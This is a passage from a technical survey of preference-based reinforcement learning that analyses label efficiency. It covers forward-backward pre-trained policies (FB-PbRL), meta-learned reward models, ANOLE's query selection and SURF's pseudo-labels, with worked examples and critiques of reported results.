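To bring in preferences, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the backward features, $r(s) = B(s)^\top\psi$. Substituting this into the formula for $z_r$ gives

$$z = H_B\,\psi, \qquad H_B = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s)B(s)^\top\big]$$

If $H_B$ is invertible, every weight vector $\psi$ corresponds to exactly one $z$, so finding the reward also finds the policy. Let $\bar B(\sigma)$ be the average of the backward features over a segment. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

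$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-z^\top H_B^{-1}(\bar B(\sigma^1)-\bar B(\sigma^0))\big)}$$

With $B$ frozen, this is logistic regression with 50 or 100 unknowns. The exponent is linear in $z$, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in $z$ and gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution.

On the chain, suppose one clip shows the agent staying in room 1 and another in room 3. Their average features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the teacher prefers room 3. Starting from $z = 0$ with a step size of 1, the correction is half the difference, so $z$ becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5). From room 1, moving right is now worth −0.25, and staying one more step first is worth −0.625. From room 2, moving right is worth 0.5, and staying one more step first is worth 0.25. One label is enough to select the policy that walks to room 3, even from room 2, which neither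 clip showed. An ordinary reward model with the same features would learn the same rewards from this label, but an agent would still have to train on those rewards.

As with Bayesian REX, there are fewer unknowns to learn, provided the features contain what the teacher cares about. Yang and colleagues adapt Zhu and colleagues' bound to get a guarantee for the policy. With $n$ labels and probability at least $1-\delta$, its shortfall from the optimal value is at most of order

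$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda}\;+\;\varepsilon_{FB}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small positive constant, and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how well the compared clips cover the least-covered direction in feature space. With fewer labels than features, some direction has no coverage and $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero. The last term, $\varepsilon_{FB}$, is the error of the pre-trained policies, which more labels do not reduce.

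### When the preference loss is a contrastive loss

The loss for $z$ resembles REED's contrastive loss, with the preferred clip as the right answer and the rejected clip as the only wrong one. Yang and colleagues show that the loss for $z$ equals that of SimCLR, a method for learning image features, when the reward is linear in the backward features and $H_B$ is the identity matrix.

The FB-PbRL paper tested whether reward is linear in the learned features by freezing them and fitting the true rewards of 10,000 transitions. It calls the errors extremely low, but the mean squared error on Cheetah-walk was 0.058, which is a typical error of 0.24 per step on a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. On PointMass the errors were at most 0.004, but the agent reached the goal so rarely in these data that predicting zero everywhere might have done nearly as well.

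The auxiliary loss pushes $H_B$ towards the identity. When Yang and colleagues checked the walker, all the eigenvalues of $H_B$ stayed above 0.0001. That makes the matrix invertible, but it doesn't show that $H_B$ is close to the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1.

The code also replaces the inner product with a cosine and rescales $z$ to a fixed length after every update. The convexity proof doesn't strictly cover this version, because vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which isn't convex. This may matter little in practice, since the search still involves far fewer unknowns than training a reward network. The equivalence doesn't add information to the labels, because under these conditions the contrastive loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

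### Fine-tuning, without the convexity

A frozen model has to serve every $z$ at once, so its policy for any particular $z$ is only roughly right. The $z$ that best fits the labels can also lie far from the features of any clip in the data, where the policy has had little relevant training. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model for each task with a million updates, which takes about 10 hours. Each update does the following:

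1. It trains $F$ and $B$ on unlabelled transitions as before, but only for the current $z$.
2. It adjusts both $z$ and $B$ to fit a batch of preference labels.
3. It trains the policy to choose actions with a high $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

The loss is no longer convex once $B$ can change. Suppose two clips differ in a single feature by $b$, so their scores differ by $zb$. The solutions $z = 1$, $b = 2$ and $z = -1$, $b = -2$ both give a difference of 2. Halfway between them, $z$ and $b are both zero, so the clips get the same score. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either of two equally good solutions, which is impossible for a convex loss.

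Poor local minima don't seem to have been a serious problem, though. Yang and colleagues tried starting from four vectors instead of one and adding noise to $z$. Both changes slowed the search, and neither led to a better policy.

### Results with 2,000 labels

The main test covers 16 tasks, four for each robot and four for PointMass, where a point has to reach a goal in one of four rooms. A scripted teacher compared random pairs of 200-step clips and marked near-ties as ties, except on PointMass. Every method had 2,000 labels and five runs.

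Two of the baselines, OPRL and CLARIFY, choose their own queries. OPRL is Shin and colleagues' method, which here picks pairs by the disagreement of three reward networks and then trains a policy offline with an algorithm called IQL. LiRE learns its reward from ranked lists of clips, while DPPO and OPPO train a policy from preferences without a reward model. The scores are average returns per episode, with a maximum of about 1,000:

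| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | LiRE | CLARIFY | OPRL | FB-PbRL, frozen | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 272 | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 232 | 249 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 379 | 603 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 16 | 24 | 102 | 318 | 337 | 69 | 571 |

(These averages come from the individual task scores. For Cheetah, the paper prints 345 for the frozen version and 201 for OPPO, which don't match its own rows.)

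FB-PbRL achieved this lead over OPRL with random pairs, so the lead comes on top of whatever disagreement sampling contributed to OPRL.

The frozen version did much worse than OPRL on PointMass, scoring 69 against 337. Fine-tuning raised the average to 571 but didn't help with the room at the bottom right, where FB-PbRL scored 6 and OPRL 53. The exploring agent had rarely visited that room, so the pre-training data contained little information about how to get there. Most of the compared clips also had almost no reward, and labels on such clips give little information about where the goal is.

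### Human labels

Yang and colleagues also used existing human labels for two manipulation problems. In one, a robot arm presses a button from above, with 200 labels. In the other, a robot hand turns a pen, with 100 labels for each of two datasets, one recorded from human demonstrations (Pen-human) and the other from a policy that imitates demonstrations (Pen-cloned). OPRL couldn't take part because nobody was available to answer its questions. Button Press is scored by success rate and the pen tasks by return:

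| Task | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 50 | 70 | 71 |
| Pen-human | 76 | 5 | 70 |
| Pen-cloned | 75 | 14 | 89 |

FB-PbRL has a large lead on the locomotion tasks, but it roughly ties with LiRE on Button Press, where the standard deviations are about 9 points, and trails DPPO on Pen-human.

The pen results are also weak evidence about learning from preferences. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels for Pen-human and 55% of those for Pen-cloned contradicted the benchmark's reward. An agent that learned faithfully from such labels would tend to do the opposite of the benchmark task, or something the annotators valued and the benchmark doesn't measure. The agents still scored 70 to 89, which suggests that much of their skill came from the recorded behaviour. Ordinary forward-backward training had failed on this task, so Yang and colleagues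 added a term that trains the agent to imitate the data. Shin and colleagues also found, in tests on expert data, that a constant reward was enough to produce a good policy.

### Better use of labels, or better policies?

OPRL uses its labels to train a reward model, then trains the policy with IQL. FB-PbRL replaces both parts, so we can't tell from a higher return which replacement helped. If IQL can't learn a walking policy from this exploratory data even with the right reward, OPRL would fail with any number of labels, and we could learn nothing about label savings from the comparison.

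Running IQL with the true rewards would test this, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a run. On the walker, five baselines that use preferences in quite different ways all scored between 232 and 254, which suggests a common obstacle. Such similar scores would be unlikely if the quality of the learned reward had held them back. Yang and colleagues say that the low-quality data prevented existing methods from learning effective policies.

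Two other results help separate the effects. One is the frozen forward-backward model's score when $z$ is computed from the true rewards of 10,000 transitions. The other comes from an ablation that trains an ordinary reward model on the 2,000 labels and uses its predictions to guide forward-backward training.

| Domain | OPRL | Frozen, labels | Frozen, true rewards | Ordinary reward model with forward-backward training | Fine-tuned, labels |
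|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 424 | 386 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 720 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 562 | 714 | 847 |
| PointMass | 337 | 69 | 399 | not given | 571 |

The frozen model's score with labels, divided by its score with true rewards, gives a normalised return with the policy training held fixed. This return is 1.10 on Cheetah, 0.74 on Walker, 1.18 on Quadruped and 0.17 on PointMass. Imperfect knowledge of the reward therefore reduced the frozen model's score by about a quarter on Walker and by more than three quarters on PointMass, but did not measurably reduce it on Cheetah or Quadruped.

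The model fine-tuned on labels outperformed the frozen model given true rewards in all four domains. On Quadruped, the frozen model scored 562 with true rewards, while the fine-tuned model scored 847. A gain this large must come mostly from better policy training, which corresponds to a smaller $\varepsilon_{FB}$ in the guarantee.

On Cheetah and Quadruped, labels led to a better policy than the true reward did, even with a frozen model. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. The usual way of computing $z$ fits the reward as closely as possible on average, so if most states in the data are bad, the fit can still be wrong about the few states that matter. Tu and colleagues split the states into high-reward and low-reward groups and adjusted $z$ to widen the gap between the groups' predicted rewards,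 while keeping $z$ close to the usual solution. With the same true rewards and the same pre-trained models, this improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. On a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, it raised the average success rate of forward-backward models from 41% to 45%, and that of another kind of pre-trained model from 33% to 45%.

Preference labels also convey order, not exact rewards, so they may lead to a better $z$ for the same reason. The score with true rewards is therefore not an upper limit for the frozen model. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) supports this by showing that searching for a better $z$ during a few tens of episodes with true rewards improved pre-trained policies by 10% to 40%. However, in Tu and colleagues' tests, the method of *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), which corrects for the difference between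 the states in the dataset and those the policy visits, did no better on average than the usual calculation.

The ablation with an ordinary reward model gives a rough estimate of the confound's size. It uses the same kind of reward model as other methods, yet it closes 75% of the gap between OPRL and fine-tuned FB-PbRL on Cheetah, 68% on Walker and 38% on Quadruped. (The paper gives FB-PbRL's Walker average as 794 in this comparison and 763 elsewhere. With 794, the Walker figure is 64%.) So on two of the three robots, most of FB-PbRL's lead over OPRL doesn't depend on how it uses labels.

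Finding $z$ directly from preferences accounts for at most the remaining 85 to 162 points, and not all of that difference is due to labels. The ablation had a different training schedule and computes $z$ from average rewards, the step that Tu and colleagues improved without any new information about the task. The split could also err in the other direction, because projecting the ablation's learned reward onto the backward features could filter out some of the reward model's errors and so save labels.

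### From 2,000 labels to 200

FB-PbRL keeps most of its performance with far fewer labels. When Yang and colleagues cut the number from 2,000 to 200 on Quadruped, the return fell by only about 10%. This test used 25-step clips. With clips of that length, FB-PbRL scores 826 at 2,000 labels, so it should score roughly 740 at 200. OPRL scores 631 with 2,000 labels, so FB-PbRL would nominally need less than a tenth as many labels to match it.

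On the walker, FB-PbRL with fewer than 500 labels scored up to 10% lower than PSM, a pre-trained model that gets the true rewards of 10,000 transitions. PSM scores 689, so FB-PbRL would have scored about 620 at worst, more than twice OPRL's score with 2,000 labels.

Neither figure is a useful measure of how many labels FB-PbRL saves, because OPRL might not reach 620 on the walker even with a million labels. A flat curve for FB-PbRL shows that its last 1,800 labels added little, but not how many labels another method would need with equally good policy training. Plotting FB-PbRL against the ablation that uses an ordinary reward model, both at 50, 200 and 2,000 labels, would come much closer to measuring the saving.

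The way Yang and colleagues built the pairs may also have flattened the curve. All 2,000 pairs came from the same 400 clips, so each clip appeared in ten comparisons on average. If the smaller sets drew on the same clips, 200 random pairs would still have included about 250 of the 400, and many of the dropped labels would have compared clips already covered.

Shortening the clips from 200 steps to 25 did not lower the average return on the walker. The return was 763 with 200-step clips, 809 with 100, 770 with 50 and 776 with 25. These differences are hard to interpret because one task, Walker-flip, accounts for most of them. Christiano and colleagues had found longer clips more informative per comparison, but Yang and colleagues suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short clip already shows the pattern. On tasks like these, a teacher may be able to judge clips an eighth as long and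 spend much less time watching.

FB-PbRL's longer computing time partly offsets this advantage. For the four walker tasks together, FB-PbRL needed 68.5 hours on a GPU, including pre-training, while OPRL needed 44. Pre-training accounts for 18.5 of those hours and doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but fine-tuning alone still takes longer than OPRL's entire procedure.

These results all come from fixed datasets. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that collects its own experience, and it scored 665 on Quadruped, against 284 for PrefPPO. They didn't compare it with PEBBLE or REED, which both learn from far less experience than PrefPPO, so the result doesn't show whether forward-backward features save more labels than next-state prediction.

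### Other ways to adapt pre-trained behaviour

Several other recent methods use preferences to adjust behaviour that an agent has already learned. *PrefPI* (2026) starts from large pre-trained robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. In each round, the robot attempts the task several times, and training shifts the policy towards the attempts that score better on a criterion such as speed. After five rounds of 30 labelled attempts each, a robot completed its task almost twice as fast. These 150 labels adjusted a policy that already worked, which is easier than learning what the task is. Pushing the policy further from its original behaviour lowered the success rate by 20 to 30% in some tests.

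*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) avoids even the search for $z$. It pre-trains a transformer policy on many tasks, using preferences as the only feedback. On a new task, the policy takes a small set of comparisons as part of its input and adapts without changing its weights. Unlike forward-backward pre-training, this method needs preferences on the earlier tasks, which add to the total number of labels. *PrefO2O* (2026) also uses preferences from earlier tasks, transferring them to a new task as pseudo-labels.

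*FLoRA* (2025) adapts the reward instead of the policy. It starts from the reward model of a robot that can already do its job and uses the labels to adjust only a small number of parameters. For example, a four-legged robot that follows its user learns to stay on the user's right. The method often needed fewer than 100 human preferences, but the original reward model already described the task, so the labels were only needed for learning a preferred style.

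## Meta-learned reward models: few-shot preference learning

*FLoRA* starts from the reward model of a single earlier task. Hejna and Sadigh instead train a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier robot-arm tasks, and they report that it then learns a new task from a twentieth as many labels. A script generated the 1.5 million comparisons for the earlier tasks from known rewards. If people had supplied them, the method would save labels overall only after about a hundred new tasks.

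### Inner and outer updates

The training method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights from which a few training steps give good results on a new task. Let $\psi$ be the starting weights, $L$ the usual cross-entropy loss, and $D_i$ and $D'_i$ two batches of 32 comparisons from earlier task $i$:

$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i) \qquad \text{(inner update)}$$

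$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i, D'_i) \qquad \text{(outer update)}$$

The inner update simulates learning a new task from a few labels. The outer update then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss after such an inner update. Training discards the adapted weights $\psi_i$ and keeps the new starting weights.

Suppose an arm has to slide a handle, and a clip's score is $\theta$ times the distance it moves the handle to the right. In every comparison, the two clips differ by one unit of distance. The preferred clip is the one that moves the handle further right in three earlier tasks, and further left in one. Both step sizes are 1, and $\theta$ starts at 0.

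One inner update moves $\theta$ to 0.5 for each rightward task and to −0.5 for the leftward task. Each adapted model then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.62. For a rightward task, the loss after adaptation falls at a rate of 0.28 per unit increase in the starting value. This rate is the slope at the adapted value, 0.38, multiplied by 0.75 to account for the smaller inner step from a higher start. For the leftward task, the loss rises at the same rate. The net slope over the four tasks is −0.57, so the outer update moves the starting value to 0.57. With repeated updates, the starting value settles at about 1.15, where the model gives "further right" a probability of 0.76 before the new task has any labels.

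With only one weight, MAML improves little on ordinary pre-training, which would minimise the average loss and arrive at 1.10. Its advantage is clearer with two weights. Let the score be $a \cdot b$ times the distance, and suppose right is preferred in half of the earlier tasks and left in the other half. The best average prediction is 50%, which any $a$ gives if $b$ is 0, so ordinary pre-training does not favour $a = 2$ over $a = 0.1$. But one step on a single "right" label changes $b$ by half of $a$. If $a$ is 0.1, the prediction stays at 50%. If $a$ is 2, it rises to 88%, and a "left" label would lower it by the same amount. The outer update therefore increases $a$. MAML can find weights whose predictions stay neutral on what differs between tasks until one label determines it.

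Hejna and Sadigh also learned the inner step sizes. On a new task, they ran up to 40 inner steps, stopping once the model fitted 95% of the labels. If it had not reached 95% after 40 steps, they switched to an ordinary optimiser.

### Why the model goes back to its starting weights

After each round of questions, the program discards the adapted reward model and adapts the pre-trained weights again, using all the labels collected so far. It does this because MAML optimizes the pre-trained weights as a starting point for adaptation, but doesn't optimize the adapted weights for further training. For example, the first eight labels on a new task may all compare clips of an arm waving in the air. Fitting them closely may erase some of what the model learned about handles and drawers during pre-training, and further training would start from those worse weights.

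To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a baseline that started from the same pre-trained weights and then trained continuously, as PEBBLE does. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. The baseline also used a different optimiser, so the gap isn't due to the reset alone. Because the baseline also started from MAML weights, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary pre-training on the same 1.5 million comparisons would have worked as well.

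### Six new tasks with a twentieth of the labels

The main experiment used six Meta-World tasks that the pre-training had not covered, with a scripted teacher and five runs per method. The label budgets were 200 each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The method reached a success rate close to 100% on nearly all the tasks, and fell short of an agent trained on the true reward only on the button-pressing task. PEBBLE learned no useful policy with the same budgets.

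In an appendix, Hejna and Sadigh gave PEBBLE 20 times as many labels as their method, which still did as well or better. Halving their method's labels made almost no difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into. On those three tasks, their method would therefore need one-fortieth as many labels as PEBBLE, if PEBBLE needed all of its labels.

They didn't run PEBBLE at budgets in between, but the earlier REED experiments give some idea for Sweep Into, where PEBBLE scored only 0.28 with 10,000 labels and 0.53 with 20,000. The few-shot method needed 2,500 labels or fewer, so a saving of at least fourfold on this task seems a safe estimate, even though the set-ups differ. Both methods used disagreement sampling, so this saving is in addition to any that the sampling provides.

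In the appendix on locomotion, a simulated two-legged runner must keep to 1.5 m/s, a target the method has to infer from the labels. Pre-training used ten other target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 m/s, with 40,000 comparisons for each. The method converged after about 100 labels, whether the teacher answered 3, 5 or 10 questions per round. PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000 labels.

This suggests a more than tenfold saving, but the comparison favours the new method. The target speed lies in the middle of the range it had already trained on, which included 1.25 and 1.75 m/s. Hejna and Sadigh also left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, as they did for every method, because it had helped little on the robot arm. They acknowledge that it helps on locomotion. The baseline without resets did almost as well as the full method, so the starting weights account for most of the gain on this task.

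### Real users and a real arm

With budgets this small, a person can answer all the questions. One expert user, who knew the benchmarks and preference learning, trained four policies in parallel on each of four tasks, two with each method. Each policy took 36 answers for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for a two-jointed arm called Reacher, 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close, for a total of 992 answers across all the policies, counting skipped questions. The sessions lasted between 22 minutes and about an hour per task.

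The few-shot method got closer to the goal on the two simple tasks. PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but made some progress on Door Close. On both Meta-World tasks, the user skipped fewer questions with the few-shot method and agreed more often with the benchmark's reward. The pre-trained reward sends the arm towards objects early on, so the user was soon comparing a closed window with an open one. With PEBBLE, the user was still comparing two slightly different arm positions at that stage.

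Four people, including the expert, then trained Reacher policies with 48 answers per policy. For all four, the few-shot policy outperformed PEBBLE's. Performance declined only when a user's agreement with the true reward dropped below about 75%.

The tests on a physical Franka arm involved no human answers. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies in simulation with a scripted teacher, using 200 labels for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then moved them to the robot. These are the average distances from the goal:

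| Task and goal | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The few-shot policies were better every time, but none of these averages meets the paper's threshold for success, which is ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

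### What if people had labelled the earlier tasks?

The pre-training data covered 10 tasks with 25 variations each, such as different object positions, and 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, one person would need 1,250 to 2,100 hours to label the data, or roughly a working year.

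To find out when that investment would pay off, divide it by the labels that the method saves on each new task. The table assumes that PEBBLE needs the full twentyfold budget, which favours the few-shot method:

| New task like | Few-shot labels | PEBBLE labels | Saved per task | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 158 |
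| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 32 |
| Average of the six tasks | 817 | 16,333 | 15,517 | 97 |

After a thousand average tasks, the full label count would average 2,317 per task, a sevenfold reduction. If PEBBLE needed only half of its label budget, the method would break even during the 205th task instead of the 97th.

Nobody would have asked people for 1.5 million comparisons, though. Hejna and Sadigh generated them automatically, so they had no reason to use fewer, and they don't report how performance depends on the number. If a hundredth of them were enough, the method would save more labels on the first average new task than it had used beforehand. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) suggests that thousands can sometimes suffice. Its reward model was trained on 6,000 comparisons, each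 with a stated reason for the choice, from three Meta-World tasks. The model then supplied rewards for a fourth task, Pick-Place, without any new labels, and led to better policies than two baselines did. However, one of the three training tasks was Pick-Place with a wall added, so the model had already been trained on a similar task.

Two other approaches need neither preference labels nor known rewards from earlier tasks. If working policies exist for those tasks, a program can treat the behaviour of each task's own policy as better on that task than the behaviour of the other policies. Hejna and Sadigh propose this but didn't test it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) needs no earlier tasks. Its method starts with a rough reward based on prior knowledge and uses preferences to learn a correction to add to it.

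### When the earlier tasks point the wrong way

In the handle example, suppose the new task requires moving the handle further left. One step on a correct label reduces $\theta$ from its pre-trained value of 1.15 to 0.39, so the model still favours the right. A second step brings $\theta$ to −0.20. A model starting from zero would learn the correct direction after one step. This is negative transfer, where knowledge from earlier tasks makes a new one harder to learn.

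With one weight, a few more steps on the same label solve the problem. A network is harder to correct, because labels change its scores mainly for behaviour similar to the labelled clips, and the old preferences remain elsewhere. The reset also restores the unsuitable starting weights after every round, so only the growing set of labels counteracts them.

Hejna and Sadigh's closest result to this is the Door Close experiment with a human user. An arm can close a door by slamming into it, which PEBBLE could discover. The pre-trained reward instead favored grasping the handle first, as other tasks require. They say pre-training constrained the reward model too strongly. They expect training from scratch to work better on a new task very unlike the earlier ones, but they didn't test this.

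Stronger evidence comes from rewards learned from demonstrations. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports tests in simulated homes, where the reward model worked from first-person images. A model with ordinary pre-training on earlier tasks did worse on every new task than one trained from scratch. A meta-learned model did substantially better, especially on the harder tasks. Pre-training can therefore do harm even when the new tasks come from the same family as the old ones, as they did here. Averaging over tasks with different goals can be enough to cause this, which fits the two-weight example. The preference experiments lack this comparison between MAML and ordinary pre-training.

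Conversely, a few new labels can erase an earlier reward that is still needed. The *FLoRA* experiments began with a reward model for closing a drawer and added 200 labels from a simulated user who liked the arm to approach from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave high reward only to a narrow range of positions on the right, and the arm could push the table instead of the drawer. The labels contained no information about closing the drawer because the user took that for granted.

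*FLoRA* addresses this by freezing each weight matrix and learning a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. A layer of 256 by 256 weights then has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of 65,536. With 200 labels on Button Press, the adapted policy earned 1,044 on the original reward, compared with 210 after ordinary fine-tuning. On a four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side, the success rate over 20 attempts was 65% with FLoRA and 10% with ordinary fine-tuning. SURF, which adds pseudo-labels, succeeded in 75% of attempts but came close to a collision in 40%, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

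None of these fine-tuned models started from MAML weights, and the robot had to keep doing its old task, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's robot could forget its earlier tasks. Still, the results show that a working reward model can lose the preferences it has already learned when it is fine-tuned only on labels about a new one.

### ANOLE: ten questions to pick a policy

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ANOLE, which meta-learns the policies as well. During pre-training, ANOLE learns a family of policies indexed by a vector $z$ of five numbers, and a network that predicts which of two clips a teacher would prefer if $z$ represented their goal. On a new task, it samples 18 candidate vectors, asks the teacher ten questions and picks the candidate whose predictions disagree with the fewest answers. It can then use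 the corresponding policy without further training.

If the teacher never erred, the agent could drop every candidate that mispredicted an answer, and five well-chosen questions would be enough for 18 candidates. With a teacher who errs, one wrong answer could eliminate the best candidate. Ren and colleagues treat the problem as a game of twenty questions in which some answers may be false, and they borrow a measure of uncertainty from information theory called Berlekamp's volume. After $k$ of $K$ questions, a candidate with $e$ mispredicted answers has the volume

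$$\text{vol}(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{K_E - e} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

where $K_E$ is the number of wrong answers to allow for. This counts the ways in which the remaining answers could go wrong, if $z$ is the right candidate, without exceeding the allowance.

With ten questions and an allowance of two errors, each candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so the 18 candidates together have 1,008. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and one that didn't has 1 + 9 = 10. If a question splits the candidates nine to nine, the total falls to 504 whatever the teacher answers. If it splits them 17 to 1, the total falls to 216 if the teacher agrees with the one, but only to 792 if the teacher agrees with the 17. ANOLE samples 100 random pairs and queries the teacher on the one with the lowest worst-case total. It uses 18 candidates because ten perfect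 halvings would reduce 1,008 to about one.

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six locomotion problems that differ in the required direction, speed or destination, with eight runs each and a teacher who gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. ANOLE clearly outperformed both random questions and a search that drops a candidate after a single mismatch. Even choosing questions at random and counting mismatches worked better than a network trained to infer $z$ directly from the answers. At this error rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong in about a third of runs, so there were often more errors than ANOLE allowed for.

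A human participant then answered 200 questions on each of three tasks, ten per run, and got 6.2% of them wrong. The participant saw the robot's path from above with an arrow showing the required direction, so the study tested whether a person can apply a given goal, not whether ANOLE can discover one.

Ten labels are fewer than Hejna and Sadigh used on any of their tasks, but there is also much less to determine, since choosing among 18 policies takes just over four bits. On the problems where the robot must run either forwards or backwards, one correct answer is enough. The candidates all come from the range of goals seen in pre-training, so more questions won't help if the teacher wants something outside that range. The method also assumes that the environment's dynamics stay the same. Ren and colleagues gave the agent the true rewards during most of their pre-training, and they didn't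 compare ANOLE with PEBBLE, so no label saving can be calculated.

### Do the questions still matter once the prior is good?

In Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method, disagreement sampling still helped on some tasks, most clearly on Drawer Open. The first round of questions was random with or without disagreement sampling in later rounds, so the test did not measure the value of disagreement among models that have seen no labels from the new task.

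ANOLE's results depend on what kind of errors the teacher makes. With perfect answers, the simple search did as well as ANOLE. When errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which made them rare except in close comparisons, random questions did about as well as either method. Selecting questions carefully helped when the teacher made arbitrary mistakes.

A prior can also guide the choice of questions. People who teach a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others, so the system in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) estimates which features the teaching left unclear and directs its comparisons at those. In simulation, this beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, telling people which features to look at brought a further gain. The choice of questions therefore still matters with a good prior,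 though the prior may change which ones are worth asking.

### Later uses of the idea

*PrefO2O* extends this idea to the case with no labels from the new task. It trains a reward model on preferences from the source tasks, along with encoders for behaviour and preferences, and uses the reward model as the initial reward on the new task.

Much of the recent work on meta-learned rewards concerns language models, where each user counts as a task. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) represents a user's reward as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions and uses MAML to learn the starting weights. In a test on preferences from 1,287 people, with about six conversations each, the model predicted new users' choices with 64.9% accuracy. Training each user's weights separately, without meta-learning, reduced accuracy to 63.1%, below the 64.2% of a single model that ignores differences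 between users.

The meta-learned model therefore beats that single model by less than a percentage point. The headline improvement of about 1.5% over the best baselines comes from a version built on a newer pre-trained model than most of the baselines used. The gain may be small because people's tastes differ less, or less predictably, than the goals of robot-arm tasks such as opening one object and closing another. Each new user also contributed only three conversations on average for adaptation, and it's hard to learn much about someone from so few.

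*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies MAML across languages so that a reward model can adapt to a new language from few examples. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) is closer to ANOLE. It infers a vector from a user's preferences and uses it to choose which language model handles a request.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a transformer that infers the reward for a new task from a few comparisons, without gradient steps. They show that a standard transformer retains a bias in this setting that more data can't remove, and that it can adapt to new kinds of preferences if it also receives the time a person took to answer. A slow answer presumably indicates that the person found the options close, while a preference label alone doesn't record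 the size of the difference.

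## Spreading existing labels to new tasks and unlabelled clips: PEARL, VOTP and SURF

Hejna and Sadigh transfer earlier preferences to a new task through the reward model's starting weights. A program can also reuse the labels themselves. It uses a teacher's existing answers to guess the answers to thousands of unlabelled comparisons, then trains the reward model on both the answers and the guesses, which are called pseudo-labels. SURF takes pseudo-labels from the reward model's own predictions, VOTP gets them by matching unlabelled clips to labelled ones that look similar on video, and PEARL gets them by matching clips from a new task to clips from an old one.

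Pseudo-labels extend the teacher's existing answers to new tasks or unlabelled clips, without adding information about what the teacher wants. A good rule for extending them can still save many labels. On one robot-arm task, VOTP with ten labels did about as well as ordinary training with roughly a thousand, although both used randomly chosen pairs.

### SURF: keeping the confident predictions

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two steps to PEBBLE. In each round of questions, the program also draws ten unlabelled pairs of clips from the buffer for every pair the teacher labels. The reward model predicts which clip in each unlabelled pair the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task), the program adds the pair to the training data with that prediction as its label.

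A confident pseudo-label changes very little by itself. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 means that the two totals differ by 4.6. Training on such a pair pushes each step's score by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a true label on a pair where the model gave each clip a probability of 0.5.

SURF's second step, temporal cropping, strengthens the training signal from unlabelled pairs. It takes a shorter segment from each clip in a pair and keeps the pair's label. The two segments have the same length but can start at different points. If SURF keeps 45 of 50 steps, each clip has six possible starting points, so one label yields 36 slightly different pairs. For unlabelled pairs, the model predicts the preference from the full clips but trains on the crops. If cropping reduces the difference between the clips' predicted total rewards from 4.6 to 3, the loss gradient with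 respect to that difference grows in size from 0.01 to about 0.05.

Cropping assumes that the teacher would still prefer the same clip after the cut. If a walker stumbles only in its last five steps, a crop can remove the stumble while the clip keeps its label as the worse one.

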